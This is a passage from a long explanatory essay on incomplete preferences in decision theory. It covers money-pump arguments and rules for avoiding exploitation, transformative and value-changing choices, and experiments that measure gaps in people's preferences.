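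Something else must then settle the choice. Bradley borrows a distinction between choosing, which one does for a reason, and picking, which one does when no reason favors one option, as when a shopper takes one of many identical cans of soup. The shopper may pick a can in any way, but Bradley thinks some ways of picking between options with a gap are more rational than others. He recommends picking so that your choices over time fit together. When you put money in the safari box, you commit yourself to taking that box later. You can be committed without having made a plan or noticed the commitment, just as someone who asserts a claim is committed to its logical consequences without having worked them out.

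This lets Bradley answer the objection about sunk costs. Separability may be true of choosing, since past options give you no reason to act against a present preference, but those options can still guide how you pick. He also thinks this approach improves on the proposal that you should adopt one complete ranking and follow it from then on. That proposal would forbid good compromises that aren't best on any complete ranking, such as the graduate's job managing an orchestra at (7, 7), which Bradley wants to allow.

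His main argument for picking this way is that people who do it never end up with something worse than they could have had, provided their preferences are rational and stay the same. He explains why this holds in the holiday puzzle but leaves a general proof for later work. He also leaves open whether the demand is an obligation or only a "lukewarm endorsement" that other considerations can override. If it is only an endorsement, he hasn't shown that taking the box without the money is impermissible, which is the claim he wanted to save.

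### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen gives proofs for a closely related rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss, whatever series of offers it faces. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. An agent that has both properties is invulnerable.

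An agent can easily be unexploitable. Petersen assumes only that the agent passes Suzumura's test, meaning that its preferences could be extended to a complete, transitive ranking. Such an agent's preferences can't lead it through a series of trades back to where it started, even if it considers each trade without thinking about the next.

To be opportunistic, the agent needs to look ahead and remember its earlier options. Under Petersen's rule, dynamic strong maximality, the agent considers the plans still open to it at each point and sets aside any that its preferences rule out, along with any it considers exactly as good as a ruled-out plan. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not worse than another plan available at an earlier point.

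In the two-swap scheme, the graduate's plans lead to A, B or A−. She sets aside the plan that leads to A− because she prefers A. She may then keep A or swap it for B. If she swaps, her present preferences allow both B and A−, but the plan leading to A− was worse than one she had at the start, so she keeps B. In the holiday puzzle, the same reasoning leads you to take the box with the money. The rule never makes an agent choose against a preference. Like Thornley's policy, it uses the past only to decide between options the agent doesn't rank.

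Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are opportunistic on several accounts of how people plan. One kind of agent picks the plan it likes best at each point without asking whether it will later abandon it. For these agents, the result holds when there is no uncertainty, and it holds under uncertainty as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards. Another kind of agent predicts its later choices and works backwards. For these agents, the result holds under uncertainty even without that condition, but the proof requires the part of the rule about earlier plans. Petersen shows that these agents can still lose out without it. In more recent work, he assumes transitivity and looks for the most permissive rule that keeps an agent's choices consistent over time.

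These results show that an agent can avoid losses without completing its preferences. They don't refute Gustafsson's argument, because treating the rule as a requirement of rationality conflicts with separability.

A critic might also say that an agent who follows the rule effectively has complete preferences. Once the graduate has swapped law for music, she will reliably refuse A−, just as if she preferred B. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have chosen the water and may do so tomorrow. The rule also permits patterns of choice that complete preferences don't. For example, the graduate might swap A for B, swap B back for A, and then refuse to swap A for better-paid music (B+). If her preferences were complete, the first two swaps would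 mean that she was indifferent between A and B, so she would have to accept B+.

Petersen finds a limited tendency towards completion when an agent keeps meeting choices it hadn't conceived of. Its earlier picks can then rule out later ones it would otherwise have been free to make. He proves that this doesn't happen if the new choices involve only options the agent already knew about. If they bring new options, the effect has a fixed limit, and the agent never comes to rank some options.

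### Keeping what one has

The economist Michael Mandler has long defended a simpler form of protection. In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of his 2025 book *Economics without Preferences*, he argues that agents can avoid harm by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something unambiguously better. This is Bewley's status quo rule, which Mandler uses to defend the agent's rationality. If the graduate follows it, she refuses to swap A for B, so the broker's scheme never begins. She would also decline all four of Gustafsson's offers.

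She has to remember less under this rule than under Thornley's, because she needs to know only what she has now. If she somehow acquired B, she would refuse A− because it isn't better than B, whether or not she had once turned down A.

Her choices may still look irrational to an observer. On three occasions she might keep A when offered B, keep B when offered A+, and swap A for A+. If we treat each choice as a preference, she prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, which is a cycle. But she never pays to go round it. Mandler concludes that some anomalies found by behavioural economists result from rationality rather than violate it, such as the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. He adds that this account explains all of an agent's choices with one set of judgments, whereas a theory that gives her a new preference at each decision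 could fit anything she did.

However, caution can make the graduate miss a better option. Suppose she can swap A for B and will then have the chance to swap B for A+, the better-paid legal job. Mandler's rule, applied one trade at a time, makes her refuse the first swap, so she never gets A+. Under Petersen's rule, she would reject the plan of keeping A because a plan leading to A+ is available, so she would accept the first swap.

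It is debatable whether this makes the cautious graduate irrational, since she ends up no worse off than she began. Gustafsson himself does not treat a missed gain as a sign of irrationality, because some endless series of offers would then make everyone irrational, however ordinary their preferences. For example, a trader might keep offering you a little more money for as long as you like, but take it all back and charge a penalty if you never stop. Whenever you stop, you miss a sure gain that you could have had by stopping later.

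### Pizza and contracts

John Wentworth once held a view like Mandler's, that there may be nothing wrong with an agent that refuses to trade between two options in either direction. He changed his mind for reasons that he and David Lorell explain in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it binds itself to a more complete set, so we should expect it to do so.

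Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and are treated as a single agent. The pair prefers one option to another only if both friends agree, just as the graduate's two utility functions must agree.

| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Sometimes someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. If each gave up his veto, they could, and they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

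This might be a bad bargain for one of them if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer, with a 60% chance of pepperoni, 20% of anchovy and 20% of cheese. David would give up anchovy for pepperoni more often than John would give up mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. Each kind of extra swap then happens 10% of the time, so the chance of anchovy stays the same, and 10% of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

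| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Both give them up | 10% | 30% | 60% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Randomised contract | 10% | 50% | 40% | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The contract is better for both than keeping their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar improvement is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them, as the graduate does with A+, A and B. An agent without any such trio can be described by a utility function, so they conclude that agents will keep modifying themselves until no such trio remains.

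They present this as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and list several problems with it. The most important is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Thornley's reply focuses on this problem and argues that the loss comes from the veto rule, not from the gap in their preferences. If John and David know that pepperoni will be on offer after anchovy, they can accept the anchovy for that reason and keep their preferences as they are. If they don't think ahead, they won't notice what they are missing and will feel no pressure to change.

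Wentworth answered that an agent may think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered, and that small decision trees hide this difficulty. Thornley thinks such an agent can evaluate the uncertain prospect as a lottery. Suppose the graduate can swap A for B, with a 50% chance of a later offer of A+. On her two utility functions, A is worth (10, 5), B (5, 10) and A+ (11, 6). If she swaps and takes A+ when she can, her prospects are worth

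0.5 × (11, 6) + 0.5 × (5, 10) = (8, 8).

She has no preference between this and A, so she doesn't pass over anything better by keeping A. The objection that the swap can't give her anything worse than A and might give her something better relies on a principle that ignores every state in which she can't rank the results. That same principle led to the cycle among G₁, G₂ and G₃.

The pizza numbers can be read as support for Thornley. The contract is a plan that the friends jointly prefer to the plan of using their vetoes. Under Petersen's rule, a pair who could randomise and foresaw the odds would therefore never adopt the veto plan. They would get the gain by planning, and would still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni if someone later offered them a choice.

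Wentworth and Lorell's argument works better for an agent that trades without thinking ahead but has preferences shaped by something that does, such as a designer. They also mention evolution, which could select for preferences that do well without any foresight. Even here, completion isn't always an improvement. Thornley imagines that the agent must choose between A and B, and that half the time B would lead to an offer of A+, while half the time A would lead to an offer of B+. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses the better offer with a probability of

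0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is. A designer who makes it always choose A gains nothing in this respect. The designer needs to know that some offers are more likely than others. When the parties are separate people, they may also fail to agree on a contract because drafting it is expensive or because each hides how much he wants the pizza.

Where the argument succeeds, it establishes less than expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell construct their utility function by sorting the toppings into groups and numbering the groups in order. Any numbers in the same order would do, so the function doesn't determine whether the pair would take a coin flip between sausage and cheese over a guaranteed mushroom pizza. Their preferences over lotteries would also have to satisfy independence and continuity for an expected-utility function to represent them. Gustafsson also argues for these axioms,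 but his arguments for continuity and for the form of independence that the theorem needs assume completeness. His argument against cycles works without completeness: if the graduate preferred A to B, B to A− and A− to A, the broker could still take her money. Neither Thornley's policy nor Petersen's rule would protect her, since both assume that her preferences contain no such cycle.

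## What if choosing reveals or creates the values at stake?

The policies that protect the graduate from money pumps assume that her preferences stay the same from one trade to the next. The economist Frank Knight (1922), in *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation*, argued that human wants are not stable enough for economists to treat them as given. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientific reasoning requires facts that stay put, at least while the scientist is reasoning about them.
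2. Economists treat wants as facts of this kind, and explain what people do as attempts to satisfy them.
3. But wants change and grow by their nature, and people know this about themselves. What an ordinary person chiefly wants is "more, and better wants".
4. Whatever someone is aiming at is therefore provisional. A chess player acts as if nothing in life mattered more than capturing his opponent's pieces, but this is only his aim for the moment.
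5. Economists can therefore describe the form of human conduct but say little about its content. They can say that people prefer more wealth to less, but only because "wealth" covers whatever people happen to want at the time.

Knight thought people act partly to test and improve their values, and he denied that ends come first and choices follow. In a 1924 essay quoted by Econlib (2013), he called life "at bottom an exploration in the field of values". He had no objection to weighing costs or probabilities, and he accepted that if a person's ends are given, economics in a broad sense covers everything about how to pursue them.

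Psychologists have since run experiments on whether people construct their preferences when asked for them, but Knight relied mostly on everyday observation. Much of what he observed supports a weaker conclusion than his. He wrote that people can't stand a life that runs smoothly, and that a man with nothing to worry about will fall in love, hunt lions or take up an absorbing game. A lasting taste for challenge, which a utility function can include, would also explain this. A defender of the economic model could also include a want for better wants. Knight would answer that calling one want better than another requires a standard, and that people revise their standards as well. He admitted that this creates a difficulty, because anyone who criticises an end by appealing to a standard is treating the standard as another given end. He concluded that the criticism of values is not a science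 and is more like literary criticism.

His argument is stronger for decisions that matter for longer. Knight himself noted that the same thing can be constant over a short period and variable over a long one. A person's taste in sandwiches probably won't change during lunch, but a legal career lasts long enough to change what the graduate wants from it.

Knight wrote about finding our "real wants", as if they already existed, and also about wants that grow. These are different ideas. The graduate might discover something about music that would have mattered to her all along. A musical career might instead change her, so that she comes to value music more. Or she might give herself a new reason to pursue music by committing to it.

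### What a trial is worth

Defenders of expected utility can reply that exploring is itself a way to maximise utility under uncertainty. Suppose a woman is planning the next ten periods of her life. Her present way of life is worth 6 to her in each. Another, which she has never tried, is worth either 10 in each period or nothing, with equal chances, and one period is enough to find out which. If she never tries it, her total is 60. If she tries it once and then keeps whichever life is better, her total is 100 if the new life is good and 0 + 9 × 6 = 54 if it is bad. On average she gets

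0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 54 = 77,

so she should try it.

Someone who looked only one period ahead would disagree, since the new life is worth 5 on average in that period and the familiar one is worth 6. The organisation theorist James March similarly argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that firms tend to neglect exploration because its returns are less certain and arrive later than those from what they already do well.

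The result also depends on the woman being able to go back, which some choices, such as becoming a parent, don't allow. If she had to keep the new life for all ten periods, it would be worth only 0.5 × 100 = 50, and she should stay as she is.

Even when she can go back, the calculation also assumes that she can list the ways the new life might turn out and has a probability for each. And it assumes there is one standpoint from which to score both lives, so that a 10 and a 6 mean the same thing before and after the trial. These assumptions are harmless when someone tries a new restaurant, but they can fail when someone is deciding how to live.

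### Values that are unknown

In a simple case of discovery, all three assumptions hold. Someone who has never eaten a durian will either like it or not, she can estimate the chances, and one bite won't change what she looks for in a fruit. Her preferences over outcomes can be complete even though she doesn't know which outcome she will get.

When we choose lunch, to use an example from *The Problem of Transformative Experience* in The Philosophers' Magazine, we can usually imagine eating the salad and the sandwich and pick the one we expect to enjoy more. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't make many important choices this way, because we must have some experiences to know what they are like. She calls these experiences epistemically transformative, and her examples include seeing red for the first time, tasting Vegemite and having a child.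 If a woman can't know what motherhood would be like for her, Paul argues, she can't assign it a value, so she can't calculate the expected utility of having a child. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to find out what motherhood is like, a discovery she may still be able to value.

Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, replies that people usually know enough to assign at least a rough value. A woman considering motherhood can ask parents who resemble her what it is like, and she has already had many experiences that resemble parts of motherhood. Chang also discusses Mike May, who in 1999 regained some of his sight after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he might have thought there was a 50% chance that seeing would thrill him, a 35% chance that it would confuse and depress him, and a 10% chance that it would scare him. He had been thrilled, confused and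 scared before, so he could put a rough value on each outcome.

Chang adds that what an experience feels like is only part of what matters. For instance, May could value being less dependent on other people without knowing what it is like to see. *Transformative decisions* (Reuter and Messerli, 2018) presents data suggesting that the value of the experience itself often plays only a minor role in such decisions. This makes Paul's argument less important in practice, though it doesn't help someone who cares mainly about what the experience will be like.

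Chang's reply seems right as a defence of rational choice, but it gives less support to completeness. Suppose May scores a thrilling life with sight at 10, a frightening one at 0, and the remaining 5% of cases at 5. He can say only that a confusing and depressing life with sight is worth between 1 and 4. The operation is then worth between 5.6 and 6.65. If his life without sight is worth 6, he has a preferential gap, and adding 0.1 to the value of either option doesn't close it. Chang's own comparisons avoid this problem because one option is so much better than the other, as when she points out that having a child will be better than being skinned alive. A rough value is enough for that comparison, but it may not settle whether having a child is better than remaining childless.

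### Outcomes nobody has listed

The list of possibilities can also be incomplete. A new way of life may bring friends, skills and worries that the woman has never imagined. Savage's small worlds omit these, but they can affect how her choice turns out.

The economist Peter Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, tries to extend expected utility to such cases. An ordinary decision tree shows every choice and chance event that might follow a decision, and each branch ends in a consequence with a known utility. The agent works backwards from these utilities to find the best first step. Hammond instead cuts a branch off where the agent can't analyse it further, and attaches a "subjective evaluation", a number that estimates how well things would go from there.

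Hammond also allows the tree to be "enlivened", meaning that it gains branches the agent had left out, perhaps because she could not foresee them. For example, an investor may come to want goods that nobody has yet invented. Another example is Odysseus, whose decision tree grows as the sorceress Circe advises him about the Sirens. Other economists model surprises by assuming a set of states large enough to include everything an agent could ever conceive of. Hammond does not assume such a set, because the agent could never write it down. His main result is that the earlier justifications of expected utility in decision trees can be adapted to enlivened trees, with subjective evaluations replacing some of the consequences.

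We can apply his idea to the woman with ten periods. Suppose she now gives the new life a 40% chance of being worth 10 a period, a 40% chance of being worth nothing, and a 20% chance of turning out in some way she hasn't thought of. If she evaluates this last branch at 70 in total, trying the new life is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 54 + 0.2 × 70 = 75.6.

The 70 is little more than a guess, but that hardly matters here. If it were 0, the trial would still be worth 61.6, and she would do better by staying as she is only if the guess were below −8. In a closer choice, or one that might end in disaster, the answer could depend entirely on the guess.

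Hammond's evaluations are single real numbers, so an agent who has them can compare any two branches. Chess programs can evaluate positions this way, but the graduate has no goal comparable to winning. If she can't rank law and music after studying both, it is hard to see how she could put an exact number on a future she hasn't imagined. The model therefore handles an incomplete list of outcomes by assuming complete preferences over the branches that lead to them.

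### Choices that change the chooser

Some choices also affect the values by which the chooser judges them. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul (2021) describe transformative experiences as ones that change what we care about in ways we can't fully anticipate. They think this makes rational planning harder for both individuals and groups.

In 2006, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who doesn't want to become the "boring type" who has children. He eventually has a child and becomes as boring as he expected, but he is happy and approves of the person he has become. Ullmann-Margalit argued that there is no single utility function with which to evaluate such a choice, because the man's preferences before it differ from his preferences afterwards, and that he can only make a leap of faith.

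Suppose a man deciding whether to have a child scores a childless life at 6 points per period and fatherhood at 2, but knows that as a father he would score fatherhood at 10 and a childless life at 3. Over ten periods, his current scores favor remaining childless by 60 to 20, while his scores as a father would favor fatherhood by 100 to 30. More information wouldn't help, because he has already listed the possibilities and is certain what each would bring. He lacks a single standpoint from which to score both lives.

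This doesn't yet show that his preferences are incomplete. The axiom concerns a person's preferences at one time, and he has a definite preference at each time. His preferences become incomplete only if he tries to respect both standpoints at once. The two sets of scores then work like the functions in a multi-utility representation, and they rank the options differently.

Chang thinks standard theories of rational choice can handle the case. Under these theories, the man should by default follow his present preferences, after taking into account what he expects to prefer later. If he learns that reluctant fathers usually become happy ones, he may now be more willing to take the risk. This rule also explains why he may refuse a pill that would make him blissfully content to count blades of grass. But it is less clear why his present self should have the final say about a life that someone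 with different values will lead.

Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who wants to give his future wealth to the peasants but expects to become a conservative. He signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and asks her never to revoke it. His request seems reasonable if the young man is the real nobleman and the older one has betrayed him. But Chang points out that a person's childless self is not necessarily more real than the parent they would become.

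The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He thinks a person should evaluate a possible life by taking a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves in that life would give it. Past selves may count because, for example, they made sacrifices for projects that she has inherited. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reluctant father has only a present self, with weight w, and a future self, with weight 1 − w. If he remains childless, his values stay the same and both selves give that life 60. If he has a child, the average is

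20w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 80w,

which is more than 60 if w is below 0.5.

This answer depends on whether a point of utility represents the same amount of value for both selves. If we halve all the father's scores, his preferences as a father stay the same, but the average for having a child becomes 20w + 50(1 − w). This is below 60 whatever the weight, so he should now remain childless. Pettigrew recognises this problem, which also arises when we compare utilities between different people. One way to address it is to look for a difference in value that both selves would judge alike, such as that between having a bad headache and not having one, and adjust their scales until this difference is the same size on both.

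Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires everyone to use the same weights. So if the man finds every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 acceptable, he has the same problem as the woman who couldn't decide exactly how to weigh salary against free time. He can rank the two lives only by settling on a weight, and his future self might have chosen a different one.

### Learning to value something

Agnes Callard objects to treating such a change as a single decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she argues that people often acquire new values gradually and by their own effort. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class to learn to love music she doesn't yet enjoy. The student has some idea that the music is worth hearing but can't fully appreciate why. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic" because it anticipates a value she will understand better later. Until then,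 she may need to rely partly on motives she already has, such as wanting to please her teacher.

Some economists would explain the student's case without supposing that her values change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we can treat people's underlying tastes as stable and explain a growing love of music by the skill a listener acquires. On this view, the class is an investment, like the woman's trial of a new life. This fits the student fairly well if she wants more enjoyment, but it fits the reluctant father less well, because he disapproves of the person who would have that enjoyment.

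A more serious worry about Callard's account is that a recruit to a cult could have the same sort of reason as the student. He too may sense that he is missing something important and that he will understand it if he perseveres. If the cult succeeds, his later self will agree that he was right to join. So a later self's approval can't justify the effort unless we have independent grounds for trusting that self's judgment.

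Callard's account still suggests why a person might sensibly leave a gap in her preferences for a while. The student could decide today exactly how many evenings of tennis she would give up for an evening of Brahms without making her preferences inconsistent, but she would have to rely on the judgment she is trying to improve.

### Reasons that come from commitment

On Chang's view, the graduate's choice can change her by itself, before her career does. Chang imagines a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comfortable life to volunteer in a war zone. The surgeon may become a different person by making that choice, even before the work has affected her.

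*Hard Choices* explains how this might work. Some reasons are given by facts outside our control, such as law paying well. Others, which Chang calls will-based reasons, exist because we have committed ourselves to something. If the given reasons leave law and music on a par, the graduate can commit herself to the financial security of law and so make it a further reason to become a lawyer. She may then have most reason to choose law, while someone with the same options who commits to artistic expression may have most reason to choose music. Chang doesn't think either must commit. The graduate may also rationally drift into law because it is the easiest path.

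A commitment in this sense differs from a promise because nobody else has to accept it. It also differs from Thornley's policy because it need not depend on what the graduate has turned down, and she can withdraw it a moment later.

The usual objection to such views is that they allow bootstrapping, or justifying anything by choosing it. The philosopher Gerald Cohen gave the example of a Mafioso who decides to shoot his enemy in the kneecaps and thereby gives himself a reason to do it. Chang answers that commitments can create reasons only within limits set by the given reasons. The Mafioso's given reasons are strongly against shooting, so he can't outweigh them by an act of will.

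This deals with the Mafioso, but it doesn't explain how willing could create a reason. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, accepts that such powers seem mysterious, and argues that norms, human interests and values can't adequately explain them. Her positive case rests partly on freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, she argues, we could only discover and obey them. But wanting more freedom than this is weak evidence that we have it.

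A simpler explanation may be enough. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Jason Kay considers Ann, who must choose between vanilla and chocolate ice cream. She knows that neither is objectively better, but she likes vanilla and detests chocolate. Choosing vanilla is surely sensible. Kay argues that when an agent's reasons don't settle a choice, she may rationally go by what she favours, without her liking becoming a reason. He doesn't discuss views like Chang's in that paper, but we can extend his explanation to the graduate. She could follow her attachment to security and choose law without gaining any new reason. In *The Normative Insignificance of the Will*, Kay rejects the view that being committed to gardening gives someone a further reason to garden, according to the abstract on PhilArchive.

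If the pay for music rises slightly after the graduate has committed to law, she may still have most reason to choose law on Chang's view, while on the simpler view either career remains permissible. We couldn't tell which view is right by seeing her stick with law, because both allow it.

If Chang is right, a defender of expected utility might try to include the future reasons in the calculation. We can test this with the graduate's two utility functions, which assign (10, 5) to law and (5, 10) to music. Suppose a commitment adds 6 to the chosen career in both functions.

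| Commitment | Law | Music | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 5) | (5, 10) | no preference |
| To law | (16, 11) | (5, 10) | prefers law |
| To music | (10, 5) | (11, 16) | prefers music |

Either commitment would give her a preference between the two careers. But to decide which commitment to make, she has to compare committing to law and pursuing it, at (16, 11), with committing to music and pursuing it, at (11, 16), and she has no preference between these either. She can't replace them with a gamble by estimating the probability that she will commit to law, because she is still deciding whether to. A single utility function may represent her preferences over the two careers once she has committed, but she can't use it to choose the commitment.

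### Acting to find a goal

March thought that people sometimes need to act before they know what they want. In *The Technology of Foolishness* (1971), he criticised the assumption that goals must come before action, and recommended treating goals as hypotheses to try out. He also thought that a hypocrite, a bad man who professes good intentions, may be experimenting with becoming good, and that we should encourage the experiment. He defended play too, in which people temporarily suspend their usual rules to explore others.

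Following this advice, the graduate might spend a summer playing in an orchestra without first deciding that music is better than law. If the summer only gives her information, the ten-period calculation shows why it could be worthwhile. But if it changes what she cares about, she will judge the experiment by values it helped to produce. March recognised that under his approach people must choose now based on values they don't yet have, and he offered no formula for doing so.

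His advice seems most useful when an experiment is undemanding and easy to reverse, since the graduate then loses little if she judges it badly. But being able to reverse it also limits what she can learn. A summer in an orchestra may teach her a good deal about music, but it can't show her what being committed to a musical career would be like, because she will know all along that she can still go to law school.

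## Are people's preferences complete?

It is hard to measure how often people's preferences have gaps, because a person who has to choose always chooses something. If a volunteer in an experiment picks law over music, she might prefer law, be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or have misread the question. If she picks law today and music tomorrow, she might have changed her mind or like to leave some things to chance.

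An experimenter could let a subject say that she doesn't know which option she prefers. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues allowed this answer in choices between a sure sum and a gamble, and about 10% of their subjects showed some indecision. But the experimenters then chose for anyone who gave this answer, so some subjects may have avoided it to keep the choice for themselves. Later researchers have tried to give people a reason to report gaps in their preferences, or have inferred the gaps from what people do.

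### Saying "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, while another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

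Everyone received $5 and had a one-in-ten chance of a bonus, which averaged $12.10. To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use these rankings to estimate their preferences and then pick a gamble for them from a new pair. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered "I don't know", so they had a reason to give that answer whenever a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

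About 39% of participants reported a gap at least once, but gaps made up only about 3% of all answers. People who reported any gaps reported an average of 3.3 in 50 comparisons. Participants seem to have distinguished gaps from ties. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones.

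A gap could come from imprecise beliefs about the word or from unsettled attitudes to risk. Among people who were unsure of the chance of a verb, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave roughly 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still reported one. Unsettled attitudes to risk therefore seem to explain most of these gaps, even though only money was at stake. In another version, with 200 people, some gambles had hidden prizes or deliberately confusing descriptions, and 76% reported a gap.

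The original participants also chose between the same pairs of gambles without the option to report a tie or a gap, and this time they could receive the gamble they chose. When participants had stated a preference in the unforced task, they chose the other gamble in the forced task 14% of the time. About 95% of participants reversed a preference at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as indirect signs of incompleteness, and counting them brings the share of people with some gap to 98%.

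That figure is weak evidence, because a few mistakes are enough to produce it. Suppose someone with complete preferences states 45 of them and makes a mistake in 5% of the forced choices. The chance that she reverses at least one preference is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. The pattern of reversals is stronger evidence, because people reversed their preferences most often on the questions where other people reported gaps, with a correlation of about 0.8. But people also make more mistakes when two gambles are close in value, so some of these reversals may be mistakes too.

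Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the payment rule does not guarantee that participants do best by answering honestly. It also gives a participant who would most like a mixture of the two gambles no way to get one, since she can't train the algorithm to toss a coin. Nielsen and Rigotti tried two quite different algorithms and got similar answers, which makes deliberate manipulation less likely but doesn't address the objection about mixtures.

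### Paying to postpone

Someone who is indifferent between two options has no reason to pay to postpone the choice, since she loses nothing by taking either one now. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) describes a 2006 working paper by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer that used this reasoning. Subjects chose between gambles and sure sums, and postponed some choices to a later session even at a small cost. Danan and Ziegelmeyer took this to reveal "true indecisiveness". But a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she expected her tastes to change or hoped to learn something in the meantime.

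*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story in which the economist Thomas Schelling went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and bought neither. The paper reports two experiments on such choices, run in St Andrews with 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some subjects had to pick a headset from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". Each subject then made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one subject in four received the headset.

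In the second experiment, subjects started with £8. A winner lost 50p if she had deferred on the selected menu and £6 if her final choice differed from the headset she had originally picked. She learned nothing new about the headsets before her final choice. Winners in the earlier experiment could try the headsets on first, so deferring might have been a way to buy information.

Nielsen and Rigotti report that 35% of subjects used the option to defer. Subjects who were free to defer generally picked headsets more consistently with a single ranking than subjects who had to choose every time. For most of those who deferred, utility maximisation explained their choices less well than a model with transitive but incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses only when some option is at least as good as all the others. These subjects also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.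 There was some evidence that subjects who had to choose every time became more consistent during the experiment without new information, so people may have filled some gaps in their preferences just by thinking.

A person might also defer a choice between options she considers equally good, because she dislikes choosing. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, addressed this by letting people choose several options at once. He analysed the choices of 273 subjects from 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of £10 gift cards. Everyone received a pair of cards and up to £2.40 in cash. On the menu that determined their reward, deferring cost 30p and switching to a pair they had passed over cost £1.20.

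If a subject follows the incomplete-preference model from the headset study, her choices show whether she has a tie or a gap between two pairs of cards. With a tie, she chooses both or rejects both whenever they appear together. With a gap, she never chooses either while the other is on the menu, because neither is at least as good as everything available. If she can't defer, the distinction is much harder to draw from her choices. Theorists can then model her as willing to choose any option unless she prefers another available one to it, but any choices that fit this model with both ties and gaps also fit it with gaps alone.

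Gerasimou asked which model came within about five decisions of explaining each subject's 50 choices.

| Best explanation | Could defer (135 subjects) | Had to choose (138 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 30 | 61 |
| Incomplete preferences | 44 | 16 |
| Neither came close | 61 | 61 |

None of 10,000 simulated subjects who chose at random came nearly as close to any of the models. The forced version alone would suggest that complete preferences were much more common than incomplete ones, but the results of the free version suggest the opposite.

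Some of these gaps may have been temporary. When Gerasimou fitted the models separately to the free choosers' first 25 and last 25 decisions, 17 people moved from incomplete preferences to complete ones, and 8 moved the other way.

Outside a laboratory, an analyst usually can't decide which menus people face. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that this makes incomplete preferences much harder to test. If we assume completeness, someone who chooses A when she could have had B must consider A at least as good, but without that assumption we learn only that she doesn't prefer B. The paper proves that checking whether a set of choices fits any incomplete preference is computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations. It also provides tools for cases where the analyst sees only some of the options a person would have been willing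 to choose, and uses these tools to compare the complete and incomplete models on data from three earlier experiments.

### Leaving it to chance

Experimenters can adapt Savage's small-bonus test by offering a list of choices in which one option improves from row to row. Robin Cubitt and colleagues used such lists in 2015 and let people say in any row that they weren't sure. Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% of subjects said this in at least one row. But the subjects also had to name one row at which they would switch options, and only that answer affected their pay, so they had no financial reason to report accurately which rows they were unsure about.

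Cettolin and Riedl gave subjects a way to act on their indecision. Subjects made 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. They knew the mix in Urn A, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. A colleague had filled Urn B in secret. Each time, subjects could instead say that they were indifferent, and a fair random device would choose the urn. One of the 21 choices, picked at random, determined their pay.

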